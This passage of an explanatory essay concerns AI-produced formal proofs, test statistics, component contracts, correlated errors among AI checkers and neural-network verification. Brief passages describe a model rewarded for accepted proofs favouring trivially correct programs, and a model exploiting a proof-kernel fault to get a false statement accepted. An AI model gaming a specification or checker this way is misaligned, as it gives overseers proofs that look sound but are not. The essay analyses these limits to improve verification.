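Ordinary modular construction also made the large model much more capable. More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and a model never succeeded when it tried to translate a statement together with more than nine others that the statement relied on. The team instead supplied the earlier translations, already verified, and asked only for the next one.

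The models translated 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and held up the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem claims a 350-fold speed-up, based on its estimate that people would have needed 2.75 years of work to do everything by hand.

That figure compares a measurement with Theorem's own estimate. The 15 hours also cover only the six hard statements, not the time spent building the specification generator. If the generator works on other books and programs, that time will be spread across them. But translation is an unusually favourable task, because the original text supplies the specification. *Logical Foundations* is also a well-known teaching text, and the models had probably seen much of it in training. That doesn't make the proofs less valid, but the models might do worse on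 unfamiliar code.

### Proofs about software that people use

Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered or random inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with Theorem, turned such tests into proofs for 123 libraries.

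Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library. In a few weeks, Claude proved that 239 of these programs, in their compiled form, exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

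EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover each program running as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and that they rely on a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. The proofs don't cover the compiled copies of the libraries on most phones and laptops, which use other kinds of processor, or any part of a library that the 239 programs never call.

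The property is also modest. One of these libraries could read every total on an electronic invoice as zero, and the proof would still hold as long as the library didn't crash.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, which many programs use to read structured files. Claude patched some of the bugs before completing the proof, and in those cases the guarantee applies to the repaired code. OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. This is a much stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash, because it concerns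 what the code computes.

In November, Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Cryptographers care about these properties, which include forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages, and post-compromise security means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person guides one AI agent as it writes the specifications, and other agents then search for proofs without supervision.

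The proof covers the unmodified code, but only as part of a small program that sets up one-to-one chats and exchanges messages. It doesn't cover all of Signal's library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. A guarantee about the library also doesn't prevent someone from reading messages over the user's shoulder.

Both projects checked compiled machine instructions instead of the code that programmers wrote. Proving properties of hundreds of thousands of instructions is tedious, but that matters less when a model does the work. Checking the instructions directly also means that nobody has to trust the compiler, which translates source code into instructions and can introduce errors. The security company Zellic did the same for a program on x86 processors, common in ordinary computers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's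 and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that one description of the processor can be used to verify programs written in many languages.

There is less evidence about agents that write new software together with its proof. *who watches the watchers* describes one case, in which ten agents built and verified their own implementation of zlib. Like the libraries and Signal, zlib had a well-defined job before the agents started.

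### Proofs of known mathematics

Besides solving open problems, models have produced computer-checked versions of two of the most difficult proofs in mathematics. Known theorems are a good test of a model's search for proofs because mathematicians already agree on what to prove.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof is 129 pages long. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in the process.

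In October the company Axiom Math completed a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives figures for three earlier projects in which people wrote the proofs.

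| Project | Subject of the proof | Time | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2005 | A compiler for the C language | 3 person-years | 42,000 |
| seL4, 2009 | An operating system kernel | 20 person-years | 200,000 |
| Feit–Thompson, 2012 | A theorem about finite groups | 6 years | 150,000 |
| Fermat, 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification, 2026 | All finite simple groups | 24 days | 43.1 million |

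The classification depends on the Feit–Thompson theorem, among other results, so Axiom's agents covered far more of the subject in 24 days than people had covered in six years. The comparison isn't quite fair to the people, because the recent projects could use a large library of basic mathematics that volunteers had spent years writing in Lean. The 24 days are also calendar time, not a measure of work like person-years, and they leave out the computing bill. Even so, no plausible correction would close the gap.

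The work also showed why a machine check is useful even for a result experts have accepted for decades. Most of the errors Axiom's team found in the published articles were minor, such as misprints, but the team had to resolve 34 more serious departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a fault in a published argument for the theorem and proved the theorem another way (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

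Checking proofs of this size can take a lot of memory. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, tried to run Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem through Lean, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

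### When the specification is too easy to meet

A checker accepts any program that provably meets the specification, even a useless one. Suppose a company asks a model for a program that sorts unpaid invoices by amount, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof takes one line, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

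The obvious repairs leave other gaps. The table shows what could happen to three invoices for €900, €250 and €900.

| Specification | A bad program that meets it | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| In order | Always returns an empty list | (nothing) |
| In order, with as many items as the input | Replaces every amount with zero | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, with every amount in the input and no others | Drops repeats | 250, 900 |

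With the last of these programs, one supplier would never get its €900. The specification also has to require the same items the same number of times. If *a* is the input list and *b* the output, the full version is:

- whenever i < j, bᵢ ≤ bⱼ;
- for every amount v, v occurs as often in b as in a.

For these invoices, only 250, 900, 900 meets both conditions. But a program could still meet them by trying every arrangement until it found one in order. With 20 invoices there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and at a billion a second the program could take 77 years. If the company cares about speed, it has to specify that too.

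A person who spent weeks on a proof would notice that the program returned an empty list, but a model might not. Training that rewards every accepted proof would favour a program that returns an empty list, because it is the easiest to prove correct.

A specification that requires too much is an easier mistake to catch. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement, but nobody can prove it, so anyone who tries will eventually find the mistake. When a specification requires too little, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to check the specification again.

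The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't false, but weaker evidence that no definition accidentally lets in too much, since a looser list would be easier to prove complete.

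### The model that wrote the proof

The main objection is that these proofs are only about the software, not the model that wrote it. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries give no assurance about what Claude will do with a customer's email. Similarly, a verified payment rule would not make the invoice reader more accurate.

Supporters reply that the design is meant to make trusting the model unnecessary, as a gatekeeper does. Much of the harm an attacker could do with AI depends on faults in other people's software. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes proofs easy enough to produce, security may no longer depend on racing to fix each newly found weakness.

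The reply is convincing for work that ordinary code can do. In the invoice assistant, that includes the payment rule, the check digits on bank accounts and most of the matching of invoices to orders. It doesn't include reading a crumpled receipt or writing a tactful letter to a supplier whose bill was wrong. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, whose job engineers can define exactly. A user interface is more like the seat, which has guidelines and tastes but no formula. Keles is optimistic about proof in general but thinks it hopeless to call software like user interfaces formally verified.

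A related objection concerns the trust base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. As models take over the proofs, the remaining errors become concentrated in the trust base. For Signal, it includes about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which support roughly 6.5 million lines of proof. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the 26,000 lines in a little over three working weeks but would need about 16 years to read the proof. This saves an enormous amount of reviewing, provided that somebody does read the 26,000 lines.

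The kernel also has to be trusted. In August 2026, Lean's chief developer described a fault in Lean's kernel of the kind that could let it accept a false statement. A model that searches hard enough for any accepted proof might find such a fault before people do. A good defence is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel as well, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

Carelessness about what the proof covers is probably a more common problem. Xena counts about 290 papers with Lean code among the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume so. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property they proved. He argues that the shorthand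 used to be fairly safe because a proof took years and the researchers' reputations depended on choosing a property worth the effort.

Companies that sell verification report the same shift in where the work lies. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how the head of Claude Code asked a model to describe one of Anthropic's programs in Lean and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but the model had written both the description of the program and the properties to prove, so the exercise couldn't establish that the program was correct.

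The successes of 2026 mostly avoided this difficulty because something outside the model determined what to prove. The libraries had existing fuzz tests, the textbook had its Rocq original, and the theorems had been in print for decades. For Signal, people approved specifications based on a protocol that cryptographers had already studied closely. A company that wants a new invoice system has only a few pages of policy and some clerks who know the exceptions. A model can help turn these into a specification, but somebody at the company still has to notice that the draft would let a €900 bill disappear.

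Much of the optimism in the revision of Dalrymple's thesis rests on tools for this step, such as software that shows reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. The revision also concedes that how much AI can help people still depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are. If a model drafts the specification, explains it in plain English and picks the edge cases to show, a reviewer who can't read Lean still has to trust that model.

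## What tests and proofs can establish about a whole system

Suppose a company has proved that its AI assistant's payment rule is correct, and the assistant has scored well on 1,000 old invoices. The company still has to decide whether to connect the assistant to its bank account. That decision depends on how the whole assistant will behave in the future, but the proof covers only the payment rule and the test covers only past invoices.

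### What a clean test run shows

Even if the assistant gets all 1,000 invoices right, its true error rate could be above zero. If it makes mistakes independently on a fraction p of invoices, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3%, it would get 1,000 in a row right only about 5% of the time. A higher error rate would make that even less likely, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three, which Cook (2010) derives in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*.

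A company that receives 20,000 invoices a year could therefore pass every test and still expect up to 60 wrong payments a year. To show that the error rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million tests without a mistake, or 150 years of its own invoices. One mistake in the 1,000 tests would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

The rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. Invoices often don't meet these conditions. Suppose the 1,000 invoices came from 40 suppliers, and the assistant reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The company has then effectively run 40 tests, and the upper bound on the failure probability for a new supplier is about 7%.

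The test documents also have to resemble the ones the assistant will handle in use. If 2% of next year's documents are credit notes and the test included none, the assistant could get every credit note wrong, so the bound on its overall error rate would be about 2.3%. Fraudsters are a bigger problem because they look for inputs that fail, and they may send only a kind of forged letter that turns up once in a million ordinary documents.

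Rerunning a test can also make its result unreliable. If the assistant gets 970 of 1,000 invoices right, and its developers correct the 30 mistakes and run the same invoices again, a perfect score no longer supports the 0.3% bound, because they chose the corrections to suit those invoices. They need to test the corrected assistant on new ones.

### Reasoning from contracts

A proof about a whole system can start from the contracts of its parts. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to component datasheets. An engineer can analyse a design from the datasheets alone, and the result holds for any parts that meet them.

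For this to work, each part's promise has to supply what the next part assumes, and the promises together have to imply the property that people want. The contracts for the invoice assistant might look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The scan shows one complete invoice | The order number, amount and bank account are the ones printed |
| Matcher | The order number is the one printed | The order is the one the supplier is billing for |
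| Payment rule | o is the approved amount, and p is everything paid against the order so far | p + a never exceeds o |

"Never pays more than the approved order" follows from the last row alone, as long as no other part can access the bank account. A misread amount can't push the total past the limit. If the reader misreads the order number, the payment may count against a different order, but that order has a limit too.

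The claim that the system "pays the right invoice" depends on all three rows. Nobody can prove the first one, because it concerns how a trained network interprets a paper document. The company can therefore guarantee the limit but only estimate how often the right supplier gets the right amount.

Even the last row is easier to break than it looks. Suppose the company starts running two copies of the payment rule to save time. Both check the same €1,000 order at the same moment, both read p as zero, and each approves a €900 invoice, so the company pays €1,800. The proof doesn't cover this case because p no longer includes every payment. Database locks can prevent this, but someone has to recognize that one is needed.

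Handing work from one AI agent to another raises similar problems. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives four conditions for it. The first agent's output must have the right type, and its promise must imply the second agent's assumption. The second agent's rules must not forbid anything the first agent is allowed to do. The second agent's assumption must also still hold after the first has recovered from an error. This last condition would be easy to forget. For instance, a reader that times out might switch to a cheaper model that reports amounts without tax, and the matcher could not detect the change.

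### Adding up failure rates

Parts that contain trained networks will satisfy their contracts only most of the time. Suppose a system has ten parts and each violates its contract on at most 0.1% of jobs. In 10,000 jobs, each part does so at most ten times, so there are at most 100 violations in all. Every job that goes wrong involves at least one violation, so at most 100 jobs, or 1%, go wrong.

This holds whether or not the failures are independent. The total can reach 1% if they never coincide, but is only 0.1% if they always do. Writers of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have a similar method called the sum of doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls it relatively pessimistic and recommends it for small arguments in which every step is already well supported.

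Adding the parts' error rates gives a weak guarantee when the parts are unreliable. The best invoice reader that Berghaus and colleagues tested got 92.71% of fields right. Adding the error rates of seven fields guarantees only that at least about 49% of invoices are entirely correct. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 59%.

Showing that each part is reliable enough also takes a lot of testing. By the rule of three, a 0.1% bound for one part takes 3,000 clean tests, or 30,000 for all ten. Each bound still has up to a 5% risk of being wrong, so the company could be only 50% confident in all ten at once. To be 95% confident, it would need about 5,300 clean tests of each part, or 53,000 in total. Testing the whole assistant would take only 300 clean runs to support the same 1% bound.

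Testing the parts is an inefficient way to estimate how often the whole system will fail. It makes more sense when people can prove some parts correct, or when one part changes often and the others stay the same.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) shows how much a chain of checks can miss. Santos divided the value-added tax (VAT) treatment of an invoice into five steps, such as deciding which country's rules apply and looking up the rate. Ordinary code checked that each step's record had the right format and was consistent with the tax rule it cited. Each setup tried each of 40 invented cases five times.

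When a separate language-model worker handled each step, all 200 runs passed the checks, but 23% of the final answers were wrong. The error rate was 17% in setups with two or three workers and 28% with a single worker in the same framework. The study was too small to establish which division of work is best.

Santos also replaced one step's record with a wrong one in the correct format. Accuracy fell in all four of these multi-step setups, and it fell most where the work was most finely divided. Timeouts did little harm because the software detected them and tried again. Checks of this kind verify only the format, so they can't catch a wrong country code that is correctly formatted.

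### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to a component reused from Ariane 4, where its software had worked well.

The component, called the inertial reference system, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Part of its software aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. The extra running time had let Ariane 4 restart an interrupted countdown quickly, but it served no purpose on Ariane 5.

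The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large to convert. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three would stay within range. The velocity variable did stay within range on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

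When the conversion failed, the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

The software was designed for horizontal velocities below a limit that the new rocket, Ariane 5, exceeded. The project's partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier could follow the specification and still deliver a unit that would fail.

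Engineers had simulated complete flights many times before Ariane 5's first launch, but with software stand-ins for the inertial units, partly because they considered the real units already fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a simulation with the real system could have detected the failure. A proof could have exposed it too, because proving that the failed number conversion was safe would have required stating a limit on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Either method would have worked only if engineers had used Ariane 5's trajectory instead of Ariane 4's.

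### Backups and votes that share errors

Adding the failure rates of parts in a chain doesn't require the failures to be independent, but multiplying the failure rates of a unit and its backup does. If each unit fails on one flight in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. If the units share a design fault, both can fail on the same one flight in 1,000, which makes the pair no more reliable than a single unit.

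The same problem arises when a company has one AI model check another. Suppose one model accepts 10% of wrong payments and the other accepts 5%. Together they accept 0.5% if their errors are independent, and up to 5% if they aren't, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) calculate in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Between these extremes, the share of wrong payments that both accept is

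p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In tests on simple true and false claims, Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between models' answers. With that value, the two checkers would both accept about 2.1% of wrong payments, four times as many as independence predicts.

Choosing models from different developers' families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the share rose slightly.

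Larger panels have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes nine AI judges whose votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

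Better models may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both miss a question, more accurate models more often give the same wrong answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a comparison missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above about 95%. Faulty answer keys or grading may account for a few of the 17.

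### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better against random slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models asked for a whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

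The team used a fresh call to a small model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, for each move. Each call received the rules, a simple strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the new position. Software discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more often wrong. It repeated each step until one answer led every other by three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

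Meyerson and colleagues calculate the chance that the correct answer wins a step as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where p is the chance that a single vote is correct, k is the required lead, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer. The formula is easy to check. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead, and swap correct and wrong votes throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, which gives the formula.

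Suppose a single vote is wrong 1% of the time. Over the whole puzzle, the formula gives:

| Required lead | Average votes per step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Adding a fourth vote takes a third more computation and makes a run that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. The actual model made fewer errors than the one in this example, roughly one per 1,000 answers of ordinary length. At that rate, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error.

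Dividing the puzzle into single moves makes the voting practical, because two answers count as the same only if they match exactly. If each call had to produce 500 moves with a 1% error rate per move, fewer than 1% of the answers would be entirely correct.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The position on the pegs and the previous move are all the information a call needs, and every step has exactly one right answer. The prompt also supplies the strategy, so the model only has to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. They think finding a plan and dividing less tidy work into steps this small are open problems.

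The errors also seem to be mostly random. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on a variant of the puzzle, again with the method supplied, and found that their failures fit an accumulation of small random errors. Meyerson's team ran its model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because by the rule of three, up to 0.03% of steps could still fail twice, or about 315 in the full puzzle.

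In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, though discarding suspicious answers made this less common. One step took 18 votes. In the wrong answers shown for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move each time. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the wrong votes were split, which probably helped the correct answer win.

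When the model's most common answer at a step is wrong, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents this kind of problem as a hidden state that changes every voter's error rate at once. If one step in a million had this problem, the chance of finishing the puzzle would be at most about 35%, however large a lead the vote required.

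On harder questions, a model's repeated answers often agree but are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 50 answers per question from the same small model on graduate-level science. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 36 to 43% of the time, or 28% when the model reasoned step by step first.

For the invoice reader, voting would correct an occasional swapped digit. But if a coffee stain makes €1,250 look like €1,520, every vote may go to €1,520. Adding up the individual items would be a better check, because it relies on figures printed elsewhere on the invoice.

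### Properties nobody specified

Every part of a system can satisfy its contract while the whole does something its owners don't want. Suppose 200 orders of €10,000 each are open and the suppliers all send their bills on the same morning. The assistant could pay out €2 million that day without exceeding the limit on any order, even if the company needs some of that money for wages on Friday. A limit on total daily payments would prevent this, but none of the three contracts includes one.

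Tests can reveal a requirement that nobody thought to specify. For example, a clerk who looks through a month of trial payments may notice the empty account, but will only notice what happened during the trial. A proof can't reveal a missing requirement, although writing the specification may prompt somebody to think of it.

| Evidence | What it covers | What it assumes | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
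| 1,000 clean tests of the whole | An error rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence | Independent cases, drawn from the same mix as future ones | New kinds of document, fraud, reusing the test after corrections |
| Proof about one part | Every input its assumptions allow | A correct specification, proof checker and model of the surroundings | A wrong record of past payments |
| Linked contracts | A stated property of the whole | Every promise supplies the next assumption | An unstated assumption, as on Ariane 5 |
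| Added failure rates | An upper limit on how often the whole fails | Rates measured on the inputs each part really gets | Changed inputs, or too many unreliable parts |
| Votes and backups | Random slips | Mostly independent errors, with the right answer the most common | A shared mistake |

Tests and proofs are more useful together, because tests give an upper estimate of how often the assistant goes wrong and the proof limits how much each mistake can cost. If the assistant makes no mistakes on 1,000 test invoices and the company handles 20,000 a year, it should expect at most about 60 wrong payments a year. If no order exceeds €5,000, the payment rule keeps the expected loss below €300,000. Sending every invoice above €1,000 to a person lowers the limit on the assistant's own losses to €60,000, an amount that a single misread invoice could exceed without the payment rule.

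## Can abilities inside a trained network be separated and checked?

The invoice assistant's reader, a trained network, is the part that nobody can prove correct. If one part of the network read amounts and another read bank accounts, the company could check each part alone and retrain one without testing the other again. If every weight contributes a little to everything, the company can only test the network by giving it inputs and checking its outputs. The same is true of a model with a trillion parameters, so whether abilities can be separated also affects how closely people can check the models that scaling produces.

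Researchers report three kinds of result about the inside of a network, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

- Locating an ability means finding the neurons or weights it depends on. For example, an engineer might switch off 200 neurons and find that the reader can no longer read bank accounts.
- Explaining an ability means describing how those neurons do the job, well enough to predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar scan.
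- Proving a bound means showing that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range.

An engineer can locate an ability without knowing how it works. A computer can also prove a bound on a network that nobody can explain, by doing enough arithmetic.

### Bounding a network's outputs

The medicine storeroom makes a good small example. The room is x degrees from its target, and a minute later the deviation is x′ = 0.9x + u. Suppose the AI may now heat or cool the room by up to 2 degrees a minute, and a network with two neurons chooses u:

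h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, −x − 1)

u = 0.5h₂ − 0.5h₁

The neuron h₁ is active only when the room is more than a degree too warm, and h₂ only when it is more than a degree too cold. As before, a room that starts within 5 degrees of the target has to stay within 5 degrees.

A verifier passes the whole range of temperatures through the network at once, whereas a test would try one at a time. If x is anywhere from −5 to 5, each neuron's output is between 0 and 4, so u is between −2 and 2. Adding 0.9x, which is between −4.5 and 4.5, puts x′ between −6.5 and 6.5. This range is too wide to prove that the network is safe, even though it is. The calculation allowed for full heating in a room that is already 5 degrees too warm, which this network would never do.

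One remedy is to split the range of x at 0. If x is between 0 and 5, h₂ is zero, so u is between −2 and 0 and x′ is between −2 and 4.5. The cold half is the mirror image, so x′ always stays between −4.5 and 4.5, and the proof succeeds.

Another is to track how each neuron depends on x. Over the whole range, h₂ is never above the straight line 0.4(5 − x), and h₁ is never below zero. Therefore u ≤ 1 − 0.2x, and x′ ≤ 0.7x + 1, which is at most 4.5. The same argument works for the lower limit, and no split is necessary. The true range is only −2.5 to 2.5, but a looser bound is enough for verification if it is within the limit.

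*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting. Splitting can take a lot of computation because each neuron of this kind is either active or not, so two neurons have at most four combinations and 300 have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The tools usually avoid nearly all of these combinations by splitting only where a bound is too loose, but sometimes too many remain to finish in time.

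This kind of proof fits well into a modular design. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to derive a specification for the network alone from a safety property of the whole system. In the storeroom, the network's specification is that u must be between −5 − 0.9x and 5 − 0.9x whenever x is between −5 and 5. A specialised solver checks the network, and a proof assistant checks the argument about the room. Engineers write the network's specification once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for both programs. Vehicle can also turn the specification into a loss function, so that developers can train the network to meet it before trying to prove that it does.

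### From aircraft avoidance to image recognition

The best-known early networks to be checked this way belong to ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers wanted to replace a very large table of advice with 45 small networks. Each has 300 neurons, takes in five numbers about the two aircraft, and scores each of five possible instructions. In 2017 a team led by Guy Katz at Stanford checked ten properties. One is that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within certain distances and speeds.

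Those checks took from a few seconds to several days each, and some never finished. Kaulen and colleagues gave verification tools just under two minutes for each of the 186 combinations of network and property. ACAS Xu remains a favourable case for verification, because five numbers describe the whole situation and aviation experts can say which advice would be wrong.

The annual competition now includes much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 553 networks and 3,618 problems. Each problem specifies a network and a property, and a tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it within a time limit.

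| Networks | Parameters in each | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence get the same classification |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is safe over a range of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A tiny change to every pixel doesn't change the label |
| Power grid controllers | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings keep voltages and power flows close to their limits |
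| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing one pixel, or many, doesn't change the label |

A network's presence on this list doesn't mean that any tool proved anything about it. In the 2025 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082. It won again in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University came second with Vibecheck, which they created in two months using Claude Code, so large opaque models are already helping people build tools that check small networks.

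Most of the image properties concern small changes to a single picture. For the vision transformers, the property is that the label stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 of its full range. An equivalent proof about the invoice reader would show that a slight change in brightness can't turn €1,250 into €1,520 on one particular scan, but it wouldn't cover any other scan. The vision transformers, which their designers made shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them, also label only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

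The sentence filter is the closest to products people use, but its guarantee is also narrow. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies them. One version is meant to recognise people asking a chatbot whether it is human. The benchmark's designers reworded each such question in several ways and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting points. A proof covers everything inside the box, but not rewordings that fall outside it, and it doesn't check how the language model produces the 30 numbers.

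DeepMind's language model Chinchilla has about 500 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16 and five million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The lack of an exact specification may be a greater difficulty than size, since nobody can write one for a task such as reading an invoice.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Under the stricter scoring rule in 2025, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and 55 of these came from a tool that doesn't claim to give rigorous proofs. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because computers round numbers slightly differently. To catch faulty tools, one benchmark uses only problems with a hidden counterexample, so any tool that reports a proof there has a bug. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof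 that other software can check, as Lean's kernel checks proofs about ordinary programs.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Bounding a network by arithmetic alone makes no use of what people know about how it works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested whether mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what calculations a trained network performs, makes it easier to prove something about the network.

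The networks were very small transformers whose task was to output the largest of a few numbers. Four numbers, each from 0 to 63, give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. But each extra number makes this proof 64 times longer, and no such proof is possible for a language model.

The researchers found that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can therefore check, for each possible largest number, only the other numbers most likely to draw attention away from it. If the network gives the right answer in those cases, it also does so in the easier ones. This reduces the work to on the order of 64³ combinations, or about 262,000, and the total no longer multiplies by 64 with each extra number.

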